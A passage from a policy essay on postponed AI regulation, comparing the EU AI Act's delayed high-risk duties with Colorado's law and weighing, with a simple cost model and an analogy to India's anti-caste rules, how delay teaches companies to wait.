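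The EU's postponement is different. Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The lateness of the standards is well documented. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU postponed the rules without fixing them.

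Gradual tightening, as Acemoglu and Jackson describe it, requires people to obey each step before the next, stricter one begins. A legislature that is tightening a rule this way should therefore have at least one duty that officials already enforce and a later one that the people it will restrain can't postpone. Colorado has not yet begun by this test, though its law does contain one later step. In 2030, companies will lose their general sixty-day chance to correct a violation before the attorney general sues.

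The EU does better. Its bans already apply, authorities can now enforce them, and the new dates for high-risk systems are fixed. The European Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start once it had confirmed that standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for areas such as hiring. Industry experts help write those standards, so companies might have benefited if that work went slowly. But the EU has yet to show that it can enforce the rules that already apply.

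Postponement also teaches companies to wait. The EU's amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing early costs a company $100,000 and preparing in a rush after the law starts costs $150,000. If legislators drop the duty, a company that waited pays nothing. Waiting is the cheaper choice whenever

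(1 − chance that legislators drop the duty) × 150,000 < 100,000

which is true once that chance exceeds one in three. After what happened to Colorado's impact assessments, a company could reasonably believe that it does.

India's experience gives little support to delay in itself. The long period of advisory campus rules did little to prepare universities for the binding ones, which the Supreme Court soon suspended. The case for gradualism is weaker for AI than for caste, because AI is newer and delay gives its use time to become entrenched. Untouchability was already entrenched in 1950, so another year of waiting was terrible for Dalits but hardly strengthened the custom. With new software, sixteen months may be long enough for employers to reorganise their hiring around it, and the duty will then meet more resistance than it would have at the start.

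The coming year should show which kind of delay the EU has chosen. If governments appoint and fund their authorities, the remaining standards are published, and regulators bring cases under the existing bans, the extra time will have been useful. If none of this happens and companies ask for another postponement in the autumn of 2027, the fixed dates will have meant very little. In Colorado, the test will be whether rejected applicants start receiving notices in early 2027, and whether the attorney general acts against any company that sends none.
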